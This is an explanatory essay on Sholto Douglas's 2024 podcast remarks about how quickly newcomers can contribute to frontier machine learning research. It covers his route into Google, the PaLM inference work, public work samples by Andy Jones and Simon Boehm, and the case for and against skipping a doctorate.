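# Sholto Douglas on how quickly newcomers can contribute to machine learning research

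## What Douglas said in 2024 and how he entered the field

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, without a programmer writing out the rules. People who work in it disagree about how long an outsider needs before contributing to its frontier, the most advanced current work. In most sciences, people usually expect a newcomer to complete a doctorate first. Some people think machine learning is different, at least for now, because the field is young enough that a determined engineer can do useful research within months. A slogan for this view is "the ML frontier is shallow", meaning that a capable person can reach it after little specialised study.

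Sholto Douglas is often cited as an example of how quickly newcomers can contribute to machine learning research. He joined Google from management consulting, without a graduate degree, and a year and a half later had a reputation as a central figure behind Gemini, Google's family of large AI models. He told the story in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, an episode of more than three hours that the Dwarkesh Podcast released on 28 March 2024. The other guest, Trenton Bricken, worked at the AI company Anthropic on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, was a friend of both men and was not trying to test their stories.

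Patel opened with a remark by Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for work on the board game Diplomacy. Brown had said that Douglas was only 1.5 years into the field, yet people in AI knew him as "one of the most important people behind Gemini's success". This praise carries some weight because it came from a competing company, but it is one person's opinion and doesn't specify what Douglas did. Douglas said he had worked mostly on inference, the running of a model after its training.

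### Training, systems and algorithms

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network receives text split into tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts each next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions, and the process repeats on more text.

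Douglas explained to Patel that during training the program supplies the true next token whatever the model guessed, so the chips can work on every position in a text at once. When the model writes during inference, each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to produce them one by one. This difference greatly affects cost.

Researchers who work on algorithms look for better network designs and training methods. Douglas described this as a cycle of having an idea, trying it at several model sizes, and working out what went wrong. He said ideas are plentiful. Choosing among them is hard because a change that helps a small model can hurt a large one. This skill is usually called research taste. Systems engineers work on how many chips a model needs, how fast it runs on them, and what that costs. Douglas called this performance work "comparatively easier but harder in other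 respects", since so much of it is difficult low-level engineering.

His first year at Google produced a good example. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, studied how to run PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. No single chip can hold a model of that size. Engineers have to cut its matrices into pieces and spread them over many chips, which must then exchange intermediate results. The simplest method cuts each matrix along one dimension, and the chips then spend this long communicating:

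T = 2BLE / bandwidth

Here B is the number of texts in a batch, L is their length in tokens, and E is the width of the model's internal representation. The number of chips does not appear. Extra chips shorten the arithmetic but not the communication, which ends up as the bottleneck. If the engineers cut each matrix along both dimensions, the time for n chips becomes:

T = 8BLE / (√n × bandwidth)

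(This assumes the usual proportions, with an inner layer four times as wide as E.) The constant is larger, but the time now falls as chips are added. Setting the two expressions equal gives n = 16, so the second layout is faster on more than 16 chips. With this and other optimisations, Pope and colleagues got PaLM to produce a token every 29 milliseconds on 64 of Google's machine-learning chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs).

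Little of this depends on a theory of why neural networks learn. An engineering undergraduate could do the algebra. The hard part is knowing the hardware well enough to write down the right expression and then get real chips to come close to it. A strong engineer could therefore plausibly enter the field this way.

The timing may also have helped. Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues (2025) wrote in their textbook *How to Scale Your Model* that most researchers would not have needed to understand its material three or four years earlier. By 2025, in their account, promising designs routinely failed because they ran inefficiently at scale or because nobody did the work to make them efficient. Douglas arrived roughly three or four years before 2025, so if the textbook is right, he took up the speciality just as it was becoming essential and before most researchers had any reason to learn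 it.

### From robotics to Google

Douglas studied robotics as an undergraduate. onecerebral's *Building LLMs, context windows & GPT-7*, a newsletter summary of the episode, adds that he earned a degree in engineering and business at the University of Sydney in 2020 and held internships and research positions, including one at the Australian Centre for Field Robotics.

His own blog gives a better idea of what he could do by then. In *Transfer learning from play and language*, Douglas (2020) described trying, with Tristan Frizza, to reproduce published research in which a robot arm learns from recordings of people steering it through unstructured "play". Their first attempt, for a final-year university class, failed. The time it took to save camera images varied, which scrambled the link between each recorded action and its effect. They spent weeks improving the learning algorithm before finding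 that the data was at fault.

Two months later, Douglas (2021) reported in *Transfer Learning from Play and Language - Nailing the Baseline* that a new version could reliably complete more than ten tasks in a row. One simple fix was to train the model for longer. The free computing sessions they had been using tended to time out just before the model started to improve, and it had not occurred to them that ten hours of training might be too little. They also collected the play data again, because they had a habit of touching each object once and moving on, and the robot had learned to do the same instead of correcting its mistakes.

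So the 1.5 years in Brown's remark cannot include all of Douglas's preparation. The first post dates from December 2020, about twenty months before he started at Google, and the failed class project was earlier. He was new to working at a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models), but he had been building and debugging neural networks for some time.

He did not get into the graduate programmes he wanted in robotics and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and went to the consulting firm McKinsey instead. He told Patel he had explained in the first line of his cover letter that he wanted to learn what people do at work so that he could understand how to automate it.

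Douglas said he worked on his own research projects from 10pm to 2am "basically every night", and for at least six to eight hours on each day of the weekend. That is 28 hours over seven nights plus 12 to 16 at the weekend, or 40 to 44 hours a week on top of a consulting job. He did not say how many months he kept this up, so his total hours are unknown. According to onecerebral, he spent nearly two years at McKinsey, but there is no evidence that the routine lasted throughout.

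During this period Douglas changed direction after reading an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern on the "scaling hypothesis", the idea that neural networks keep gaining abilities as they get larger and are trained with more data and computing power. He became convinced that the way to solve robotics was to scale up large models that handle several kinds of input, such as images and text. He worked on this using a grant of computing time from Google's TPU Research Cloud, which lends chips to researchers free of charge. Splitting a large model over many chips is hard, and he posted questions online about how to do it properly.

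James Bradbury, then an engineer at Google, came across them. Bradbury thought he knew everyone in the world asking such questions, and his reaction, as Douglas retold it, was "Who on earth are you?" Bradbury looked at the robotics work on Douglas's blog and suggested they talk about Douglas joining Google. The blog served as a public sample of Douglas's work, but Douglas agreed with Bricken that everyone still goes through the standard interviews.

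onecerebral gives his starting date as September 2022, which fits Brown's figure: from there to the podcast is eighteen months. The newsletter has him joining "DeepMind", and that is probably the later name projected backwards. Google merged DeepMind with its own Google Brain team only in April 2023, and Pope and colleagues listed Douglas's affiliation in November 2022 simply as "Google". He later worked at the merged Google DeepMind on Gemini, and by October 2025, when he appeared on The MAD Podcast's *Sonnet 4.5 & the AI Plateau Myth* (2025), he had moved to Anthropic.

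Douglas later learned that his hiring had been an "experiment". Bradbury and a manager wanted to see what would happen if they put someone with very high enthusiasm and agency beside some of the best engineers Bradbury knew. (Agency here means the habit of choosing a problem oneself and removing whatever blocks its solution, without waiting for permission.) The mentors included Reiner Pope, Anselm Levskaya and Bradbury himself. Douglas described his first two to three months with them as formative, and credited them with many of the principles he still used.

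All three mentors co-authored the PaLM inference paper, with Pope as first author and Douglas as second. If the September date is right, the paper came out about two months after Douglas started his job. Ten authors are unlikely to have begun and finished such a project in two months, so he probably joined work already in progress. The paper is better evidence of how quickly he became useful to an expert team than of what he could have done without one.

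### What Douglas credited for his success

Patel asked both guests why they had made an impact so early. Bricken first credited luck, while Douglas first credited agency and hard work. Douglas did not claim unusual technical skill. He said Google had thousands of engineers, probably tens of thousands, who were about as good at software as he was, and that many of them might do much better on a well-defined task.

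He thought he was good at choosing tasks. He looked for very important problems that nobody had solved properly, often because one team needed something that another would not do. He would then take on the whole problem himself, working across team boundaries. When he was sure something needed to happen, he argued for it at higher and higher levels until it happened. He attributed part of this attitude to McKinsey, where he had seen how often things don't get done in organisations because no one takes direct responsibility for them.

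He also emphasized understanding both systems and algorithms. Hardware limits which algorithms are practical, and he said few people are comfortable with both. He could tell the researchers who train Gemini which designs would run well, and Google's chip designers what sort of algorithms to expect in three years. He learned some of this at Google, which employs experts in nearly everything, and he found that they would happily teach anyone who asked.

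Douglas said that he would start in some direction, convince others that it was right, and help them past whatever was blocking them. None of his impact, he said, had come from solving things alone. Access to senior people made it easier to win others over. Patel suggested that Douglas spent half his days or more programming with Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder. Douglas said they had worked together only on particular projects that interested Brin, but agreed that he had benefited from close friendships with people in the leadership and from being in the office every day.

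The last thing he added was "caring an unbelievable amount". He said that someone who cares that much checks every detail and fixes things that are not their responsibility. He was at a stage of life where he could work every hour of the week without giving up much, and he defended colleagues with families who chose not to.

Like other successful people who explain their own success, Douglas could not observe what would have happened without the mentors, or with the same habits at a different company.

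### Whether he said the frontier is shallow

Douglas did not use the slogan himself. It summarizes the interview, and it fits some of Patel's and Bricken's remarks better than his. The word "shallow" does not appear in the transcript, and Douglas never promised that newcomers in general can contribute within months.

The closest remark comes from Patel, a few minutes before the end. He had asked about Gemini's "bus factor", the number of people a project cannot do without, and Douglas had answered that several people were critical. Patel then said it was interesting that people like Douglas can enter the field and "in a year or so you're making important contributions", which he doubted would be possible in a biology lab. Neither guest responded to this point. Bricken replied that deep learning research is an art, in which people learn from experience how to read the curves that track a model's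 training. Douglas said he found it very hard to hire people who can give those around them enough context to know which problem to work on.

Bricken, not Douglas, said that you can become world-class at something amazingly quickly because most people are not trying that hard, and he was quoting a friend. Douglas responded warmly. He had once ranked about 42nd in the world in men's foil fencing, and said the experience had shown him what very hard work can do. But he was talking about effort in general, and fencing is not a field where newcomers can quickly reach the top level.

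Some of Douglas's other remarks fit poorly with the slogan. He asked why labs couldn't add hundreds or thousands of engineers if the work is so valuable, and answered that engineering labour was no scarcer than computing power or taste. Bricken objected that his own interpretability team badly wanted more engineers. When Patel suggested that a fast learner like Douglas might be worth more than a recruit from graduate school, Douglas agreed that a fresh perspective helps, but added that he had been obsessively reading papers every night before Google hired him.

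## The case that newcomers can contribute quickly

### What makes a field deep

One way to measure a field's depth is by how long a capable person needs to reach its frontier. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of innovators may have more to learn before it can add anything. People can respond by studying longer or specialising more narrowly, but narrow specialists can do less on their own and depend more on teams. Neither Douglas nor Bricken used this framework, but it suggests that in a shallow field, where little knowledge has accumulated, newcomers should reach the frontier quickly and one person should still be able to understand most of the subject.

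Speed alone is weak evidence, though. In Jones's data on inventors, age at first invention, specialisation and teamwork all rose over time. But according to the abstract quoted in Organizations and Markets' *Ben Jones on the Burden of Knowledge* (2009), specialisation and teamwork were greater in deeper fields, while age at first invention hardly varied between fields. Inventors in deeper fields seem to have coped by mastering a smaller part of the subject. A newcomer who quickly publishes in machine learning may have done the same. Douglas's breadth is therefore better evidence than his speed, since after eighteen months he was advising both the people who trained Gemini and those who designed Google's chips.

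A field's depth also depends on how well people explain what they know. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah, who leads the interpretability team that Bricken joined at Anthropic, compared reaching research level to climbing a mountain. In mathematics the climb takes years. Olah thinks a good part of it is "research debt", meaning poor explanations, bad notation and ideas that nobody has finished working out. If that's right, a good enough explanation can make a field shallower without any new discovery.

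### Why machine learning might be shallow

Douglas told Patel that much of the field's early theoretical understanding no longer held. Veterans have less of a lead over newcomers when the theories they spent years studying have stopped predicting what happens. In physics, by contrast, students have to learn old theories because they still give the right answers over a wide range of conditions.

Experiments have to settle most questions in machine learning research. Bricken compared the research community to evolution because it tries variations on existing designs and keeps whatever works. Douglas said the best researchers he had seen could all try ideas extremely fast, and that "cycle time separates people". Someone who gets a result every working day gets as many in one year as someone who gets one a week does in five. Choosing experiments worth running still takes research taste, but a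 newcomer who works fast could plausibly catch up with a slower veteran.

Much of this speed comes from programming skill, which a newcomer may already have. Douglas quoted the programmer John Carmack's remark that for the first time one could imagine writing AI in 10,000 lines of code. Douglas thought most training code could plausibly be pared down to that length, which one person can read. He had also heard that Alec Radford, who did much of OpenAI's pioneering work, mostly uses a notebook (an interactive document for running short pieces of code) while someone else turns the results into production software. Working alone avoids the delays of a shared code base.

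Douglas also said that people from a particular academic background often try to solve every problem with that field's methods, while the best researchers borrow from reinforcement learning, optimisation theory and systems engineering. During his self-study he read papers on language, vision and robotics, whereas a doctoral student usually has to concentrate on one of these areas. He noticed patterns across the three areas that foreshadowed some of his later work.

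Olah made a related point about combinations of skills. His early contributions were mostly illustrations of complicated ideas. He wasn't exceptionally good at art or exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but he thought he might have been the best in the world at combining the two for a while. Twenty skills make 190 pairs, and universities prepare people for very few of them. Most pairs are useless, so choosing one also takes judgement, but a newcomer with an unusual background may face little competition.

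The speakers' last explanation was that organisations leave valuable problems unsolved. Patel described managers who check on a project after some weeks, hear that it needs lawyers, and later find that nobody has contacted any. Bricken said that when a fault in someone else's code blocks him, he fixes it himself, or at least patches it well enough to get results. Such problems can need more persistence than specialised knowledge. But every large organisation has them, and only insiders can solve them. They help explain why Douglas did well at Google, but are much weaker evidence that machine learning itself is shallow.

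The rest of the argument is about the field. If theory is a poor guide and fast experiments matter most, a strong programmer already has many of the skills the work requires and might learn the others in months. This depends heavily on how strong the programmer is.

### Two projects that impressed the labs

Douglas said that employers look for agency and the ability to do something at a world-class level. He gave two examples of public work samples that showed both.

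In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones (not Benjamin Jones) asked whether experiments on easy problems, which take little computing power, can predict the results of experiments on hard ones, which take much more. Earlier researchers had found "scaling laws", regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, its data or the computing power used to train it, by varying the model while keeping the problem fixed. Jones varied the problem as well. He used Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board, because a larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules.

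He trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network improves by playing against itself. A search through possible moves strengthens the network's play, and the network then learns from those stronger games. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each.

Players' strength rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Elo is the rating system used in chess, in which a lead of d points gives this chance of winning:

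P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Doubling the compute adds 500 × log₁₀2, or about 150 points, which gives a 70% chance of winning. Jones rounded this to two thirds. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Most importantly for someone without a large budget, curves he fitted to small boards accurately predicted the results on larger ones.

Jones also found that more computing power in training could replace computing power used during a game. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search needed by a factor of about fifteen, until there was no search left to remove. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) later counted this research among the earliest examples of scaling with compute in reinforcement learning, and reported that Neumann and Gros had found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. Jones had warned that the smooth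 relationship between compute and strength might be peculiar to Hex, but Neumann and Gros's result suggests that it is not.

All the training took about 500 hours on one type of consumer graphics card, or about three weeks on a single card, and evaluation took another 100 hours. Jones kept the compute low by running both the game and the search on the graphics chip, with about 32,000 boards in play at once. He also found that a network with 500,000 parameters could play 9×9 Hex perfectly, while an open-source Go system he used as a comparison had about 20 million parameters.

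The project fits the idea of a shallow frontier well. By Jones's account, researchers began paying attention to scaling laws only after a 2017 paper, so there were about four years of closely related work to read. But Jones started with some advantages. He had released a simulator that runs on graphics chips in July 2020, and he had a grant from Survival & Flourishing. He also had advice from several people at the frontier, including Jared Kaplan, lead author of a central 2020 paper on scaling laws, who suggested the experiment on training and search. Computing power was cheap for this project, but that kind of expert advice is harder to get.

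As Douglas understood it, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to hire Jones almost as soon as the paper appeared. By November 2021 Jones worked at Anthropic, where he published an early statement of the case for newcomers, *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*. He wrote that a shortage of excellent engineers was limiting Anthropic's safety research, and that the main safety labs wanted to immediately interview anyone who could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine learning library or fix a serious bug in it. He also asked readers whether they could reach that point "with a month or two of effort".

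Jones reasoned that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had made it possible to study some safety problems by experiment. These experiments needed a lot of custom software, which few people in AI safety had learned to build. He pointed out that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. Jones (2021) went further in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic*, a message to a mailing list for women in machine learning, and wrote that contributing code to such libraries is "what all our research reduces to".

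The post supports a narrower claim than the slogan. Every engineer at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before moving into AI safety, and Jones treated this as a hard requirement and familiarity with machine learning papers as optional. He also said the projects had hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code, far more than Carmack's 10,000. On this account, newcomers need only shallow research knowledge, but the engineering skill they need can take years to learn. Jones had planned a companion post on how to reach the required standard, and found the subject much harder than he had expected.

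Douglas's other example was Simon Boehm, who worked on performance at Anthropic. Boehm's *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance* (2022) describes how he wrote a program to multiply matrices on an Nvidia graphics chip and improved it step by step until it was nearly as fast as Nvidia's own library. Matrix multiplication accounts for almost all the arithmetic in large neural networks.

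The chip works on thousands of small tasks at once. In Boehm's simplest version, each task calculates one entry of the result and fetches all the numbers it needs from the chip's main memory. For matrices with 4,092 rows and columns, this could mean moving 548 gigabytes, although the data involved total only 268 megabytes. Boehm calculated that a good program should need about 4.5 milliseconds for arithmetic and well under one millisecond for memory access. The simple version took about half a second and ran at 1.3% of the speed of Nvidia's library.

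Almost all the improvement came from moving less data, or moving it more efficiently. Having neighbouring tasks read neighbouring addresses let the chip combine their requests, which raised the figure to 8.5%. Keeping blocks of numbers in a small, fast memory raised it to 12.8%. Boehm then had each task calculate an 8×8 square of results, so it could use each number it fetched several times, and reached 68.7%. Further tuning raised the figure to 93.7%.

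Boehm needed two weekends to get to about 80% and four more for the rest. A beginner might take longer, because Boehm had already written a similar guide for ordinary processors and began by experimenting with another programmer's code before rewriting everything himself. He did not beat Nvidia, but he contributed an explanation that Douglas considered the standard reference on the subject. Douglas said work like this would make him want to interview or hire its author, but he didn't say it was how Boehm got his job.

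This sort of expertise can quickly lose its value. *Outperforming cuBLAS on H100*, a sequel to Boehm's guide, reports that Boehm's method reaches only 4% of the library's speed on a newer Nvidia chip, the H100. Veterans had to learn new techniques along with everyone else, but Boehm's clear public explanation left less to learn. The sequel starts from that guide and reaches 107% of the library's speed for one large matrix size.

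### People who came from elsewhere

Some of the other examples in the interview are people whom a frontier lab hired or trained without the usual credentials. Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, had told Douglas that one of the most important hires Dean ever made came from a cold email. The sender, Olah, had no formal background in machine learning.

Olah had left university to support an acquaintance whom the police wrongly suspected of making bombs. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 and two years to work on whatever he liked. He told 80,000 Hours that he had spent a week writing some of his most important emails, and that a good message shows a real understanding of the recipient's research. He still thought that almost everyone who asked him whether to go to university should go. The exceptions were people who had already completed a large project without anyone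 making them do it.

Patel asked whether Google had repeated the experiment of hiring someone like Douglas. Douglas mentioned Enrique, his closest collaborator, who had moved to the team from Google Search. Enrique had not gone to university, and Douglas called him "ridiculously impactful" and the stronger engineer of the two. Enrique is a good example of success without a degree, but because he already worked at Google, his case is better evidence about moving between kinds of software engineering than about entering from outside.

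The Google Brain residency is better evidence because it involved a whole group. Google started this one-year programme in 2016 to teach people to do machine learning research. *Google Brain Residency Program* (2017) describes a first class with qualifications from bachelor's degrees to doctorates, in subjects including physics, biology and neuroscience. Some residents had years of industry experience. Within the year, the class had published more than 30 papers at leading venues, according to Google Research's *The Google Brain Residency Program*. Meckley (2019), in *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program*, gives the size of that class as 27, so the residents averaged more than one paper each.

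Douglas called the residency "astonishingly effective" at finding good people without strong backgrounds in machine learning. The program shows that a year can be enough to move from another field to published research. But the residents had mentors and Google's computers, and some already held doctorates, so someone studying alone may not get the same result. The figures come from Google, and they count papers without measuring their importance.

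Bricken's route was less direct. He entered graduate school to work on machine learning for protein design but moved into computational neuroscience, where he said he had "no business" being. At 22 he wrote a paper linking a part of the brain called the cerebellum to attention, the operation language models use to relate words to one another. He then worked on sparsity, in which only a few of a network's neurons are active at a time.

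At a conference, Bricken happened to join a group that included Tristan Hume of Anthropic and mentioned his work, which was closely related to something Anthropic was studying. He sent Hume drafts, became his resident and then got a permanent job. Bricken thought he would probably have applied eventually without this meeting, but at least a year later. Douglas replied that going to conferences makes this kind of luck more likely, and that his own independent projects had served the same purpose.

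Bricken was new to the lab, but he already knew the problem. While visiting Berkeley he had worked with Bruno Olshausen, who helped to originate sparse coding in the 1990s. Sparse coding represents each input as a combination of a few elements from a large "dictionary", and Bricken said his team at Anthropic had used this method ever since. So one of the interview's main examples of rapid success depended on theory more than twenty years old. That theory came from another field, which supports the argument for broad reading, but the example also shows that older specialised knowledge can still be very valuable.

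### The advice in 2025

Douglas, by then at Anthropic, repeated the advice in 2025 in *AMA*, where he and Patel answered listeners' questions. Patel was sceptical of career advice in general, but Douglas made an exception for getting close to the frontier, where he said it is "remarkably obvious" what the problems are. He meant that people should study a technical subject until they can see its open questions. Patel wondered whether newcomers could still get noticed by fixing an open problem in public code. Douglas answered that this was still what Anthropic looked for in hiring.

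He and Bricken were more specific when Patel, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, asked for a problem that would impress people if a newcomer solved it. Douglas suggested building on Andy Jones's paper by studying scaling laws for reinforcement learning in language models. One open question was whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

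1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 400. Training that raises the success rate to 50% makes the model far more useful without necessarily teaching it anything new. Patel cited a study from Tsinghua University in which base models without this training, given enough attempts, did as well as models with it. Douglas doubted that the study had used enough reinforcement learning to settle whether it teaches models anything new. Researchers can investigate the question on models whose weights are public, as he believed the Tsinghua team had done.

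Douglas also recommended performance engineering, which was how he had entered the field. He said anyone who wrote an extremely efficient transformer (the standard design for language models) for one of the main AI chips would have a "pretty high likelihood" of a job offer. Few people can take full responsibility for a model's speed, and people who do this work develop intuitions that carry over to model design. One of his favourite thinkers on model design at Anthropic had a background in programming graphics chips.

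Bricken proposed "model diffing", or comparing the internals of models to find what has changed between them. He also wanted to know whether a model that has been tricked by a user into ignoring its safety training uses features researchers have already identified or something their methods miss. For people who wanted support, he recommended the research training programme MATS, Anthropic's own fellowship, or applying for a job. Many of his colleagues had come from completely different fields, and he told listeners they didn't need "permission from some abstract entity" to get involved.

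Both men worked for Anthropic, which was recruiting, as Patel pointed out with a joke about Bricken's equity. They were well placed to know what the company wanted, but they also had a reason to encourage applicants.

Douglas also had a new reason for optimism, because AI had made technical subjects much easier to learn by giving everyone a tutor. He still told students to acquire technical depth. He expected that within about a year, AI agents would do close to a day of a junior engineer's work. AI could therefore help newcomers learn while taking over some of the simpler tasks through which they have proved themselves.

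## Reasons to doubt that the route is general

A web search that was not exhaustive found no published criticism of this advice that names Douglas or the 2024 episode. The main objections come from people writing about careers in science or AI safety in general, and from remarks by Douglas, Bricken and Patel themselves.

### Success stories and success rates

An interview with two successful researchers can't show how often their route works. Judging a strategy only by the people it worked for is an error known as survivorship bias.

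Suppose 1,000 people with full-time jobs study machine learning every night for a year, and AI labs hire ten of them. A podcaster who interviews all ten will learn that every one of them studied at night. The interviews would be the same if only 20 people had tried and the labs had hired ten. The podcaster can't tell whether the success rate is 1% or 50%, because nobody has counted the people who tried and failed.

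Even an accurate success rate for night study wouldn't show that the studying helped. Suppose another 1,000 people, just as able, went to graduate school instead and labs hired 30 of them. Night study would then be the worse choice, even if all ten people hired after it sincerely recommended it.

Hemprich-Bennett, Rabaiotti and Kennedy made this complaint about academic careers in *Beware survivorship bias in scientific careers advice*, published in *Nature* in 2021. They put some of their own success down to hard work and much of it to luck and circumstances. Dani Rabaiotti, an ecologist, wrote her first book because of an unplanned Twitter hashtag, and the money from the book later paid for six months off between her doctorate and her next job. Emma Kennedy left English literature because she couldn't afford to live on insecure, badly paid teaching work. They were especially wary of advice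 to work long hours, which tends to come from people who have no disability, no children to collect and no second job.

Douglas's night-time research took about as many hours as a second full-time job, and he acknowledged in the interview that he was lucky to be at a stage of life that allowed this. Bricken told Patel that he had been "very privileged to have a really nice safety net", which let him take risks such as cancelling a rotation in his first year of graduate school to work on what became his cerebellum paper.

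Both men also talked about luck, and Douglas compared conferences and independent projects to "shots on goal". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each project has a 2% chance of getting its author noticed, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten projects succeeds is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Ten projects are much better than one, but 82% of the people who followed the advice faithfully would still go unnoticed. Patel said that people tend to attribute their own success to chance but see other people's as inevitable. If he's right, listeners will probably see less luck in Douglas's career than Douglas does.

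Success stories are still good evidence against the claim that nobody can do this research without a doctorate, since one counterexample is enough to refute it. Douglas and Bricken also know something about hiring, where they can see failures as well as successes. Bricken mentioned candidates who seem really great and then "actually just can't code". But employers only see the people who apply or get noticed, and not, for example, someone whose blog Bradbury didn't come across.

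A figure that includes everyone who started is more useful. Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has mentored 50 junior researchers, and seven of them (14%) now work at major AI companies, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast. This is not quite a success rate for newcomers in general, because some of the other 43 may be doing good research elsewhere, and all 50 had an expert mentor.

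### Mentors and doctorates

Mentoring may be the hardest part of Douglas's story to copy. Patel said Bradbury's time was worth something like hundreds of millions of dollars, and compared the arrangement to aristocratic tutoring. He thought labs should do it at scale if it worked so well. Douglas largely agreed. But labs can only do this if they have enough people like Bradbury and are willing to have them spend time on beginners.

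Doctoral programmes are the usual way to provide mentors in large numbers. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan argued in a LessWrong post that people entering AI safety undervalue these programmes. The post mainly gives the opinions of Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI. His argument is about "research leads", people who develop their own research directions and decide how to respond to the results. He estimated that it typically takes about five years to become one. He doesn't think most people in the field should do a PhD, and he says engineers on a great team learn to carry out experiments faster than doctoral students do.

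Gleave's main reason is feedback. Testing an idea can easily take six months, while an experienced mentor can often tell at once how promising it is. A student who brings a mentor one idea a week gets 26 judgements in the time it would take to test one, and can learn the reasoning behind them. Independent researchers usually lack this feedback. Engineers at labs have expert colleagues but mostly work on other people's ideas, so they get less practice at choosing their own.

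One commenter objected that many PhD programmes teach bad methods, reward obscure writing and sometimes encourage fraud. Gleave sympathised with much of this but thought that even a mediocre programme trains students to compare results with a baseline, repeat experiments with different random seeds and report confidence intervals. He said these basic habits were "remarkably often missing" from the work of people in AI safety who had neither a PhD nor close mentoring.

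An invented case shows why this matters. Suppose a new training method scores 71% on a test and the standard method, the baseline, scores 69%. Training starts from random numbers, so the score changes with the seed used to generate them. If the scores have a standard deviation of three points, and each average comes from five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is:

2 ± 2.3 × 3 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 2 ± 4.4 points

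The new method could be better by more than six points or worse by more than two. With only one run of each method, the result would be even less certain, but someone might well report it as an improvement.

Learning this formula doesn't take five years. The habit of doubting a result one wants to believe may take longer to acquire, and a good mentor can help with that outside a university too. The danger also varies with the work. Boehm's matrix program went from about 1% to 94% of the speed of Nvidia's library, a gain so large that he hardly needed repeated runs to confirm it. Being self-taught is probably safer in performance engineering than in research where effects are small or hard to measure.

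Nanda, who has no PhD himself, gave Wiblin a way to reconcile much of this. He views a PhD as an environment for learning, and thinks students should leave when they find a better opportunity. He had recently persuaded Josh Engels, a doctoral student in interpretability, to drop out a few years early and join his team, though he admitted he was biased about this decision. He thinks the important thing is who supervises the work, and warned that the most famous professors are often the worst supervisors because they have no time.

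But Nanda also partly agreed with Gleave. He said the field still needs people who can set new research agendas, and that a PhD is often better for this than a job because nobody can really stop a student from pursuing an unusual idea. Olah similarly advised that almost everyone should go to university.

It seems quite possible to become a useful engineer in a few months with good mentors, but learning to direct research usually takes years. Douglas's fast start is good evidence that someone can become a useful engineer that quickly. It is weaker evidence about learning to direct research, since he joined a large programme whose overall goal other people had already set.

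### What labs are short of

If labs already have plenty of engineers, even an excellent newcomer may add little. Douglas thought computing power and research taste limited the Gemini programme more than engineering did. When Patel asked what would happen with ten times as much computing power, Douglas guessed the programme would go perhaps five times faster.

This guess allows a rough calculation. Suppose speed depends on computing power C and the number of researchers L in this way:

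speed = k × C^a × L^(1 − a)

Here k is a constant, and the formula assumes that ten times as many researchers with ten times the computing power would make the programme ten times as fast. Douglas's guess means 10^a = 5, so a is about 0.7. Ten times as many researchers with the same computing power would then only double the speed. Patel called this an "elasticity of 0.5", apparently by dividing five by ten. Douglas also said that sharing a code base slows people down, so the true gain from hiring could easily be smaller.

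The formula treats all researchers as equal, though, and Douglas clearly didn't think they were. Someone with unusually good taste wastes fewer experiments, which has much the same effect as having more chips. Such people are very valuable, but most newcomers don't have that taste yet and need experiments and feedback to develop it.

Bricken objected that this described Gemini and not interpretability, where his team had more ideas than it could test. He said that much of the science already existed when he arrived, and the team needed someone to carry it out carefully and quickly. He described doing that work as his biggest contribution and said that quite a lot of it, though not all, was engineering.

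The two teams therefore had different shortages at the same time, so it may not be very useful to ask how deep "machine learning" is as a whole. A newcomer who can build experiments is worth most to a group that has good ideas but too few people to test them. A field can also be easy to learn and still have few jobs, if money and computing power are limited.

### From capabilities research to safety research

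Douglas became known for capabilities research, which makes AI models more able or efficient. Many people who want to follow him hope instead to do safety research, which tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. Success in capabilities research doesn't guarantee success in safety research.

Capabilities researchers usually have a number to improve, such as the time a model takes to produce each token, so they can often see that a change failed, even though they may struggle to find out why. In safety research, it can be hard to tell whether a method works. For example, Collin Burns developed a technique for finding out whether a model internally represents a statement as true. Bricken told Patel that the work was not looking good, either in replication or in actually finding such representations.

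Bricken also said that interpretability was so early-stage that researchers had to rule out bugs before they could trust a result. When an experiment gives an odd answer, they have to list all the possible causes and work through them slowly. Newcomers can find plenty to do, but they can also more easily produce results that only look like discoveries. A PhD doesn't fully solve the problem. Gleave thinks it teaches people to predict whether a project will succeed, but teaches them very little about judging whether its success would matter for safety.

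Nanda's experience suggests that engineering skill does carry over. DeepMind's safety group had recently started a small team of engineers to speed up everyone else's research, and he thought it had been "super impactful". He had also learned that companies leave many useful things undone because nobody's whole job is to look for them, and Douglas said much the same about Google. Nanda added that good safety work should usually make models somewhat more useful, since its purpose is to get them to do what people want. He would judge a project by whether it helps safety more than it helps general capabilities.

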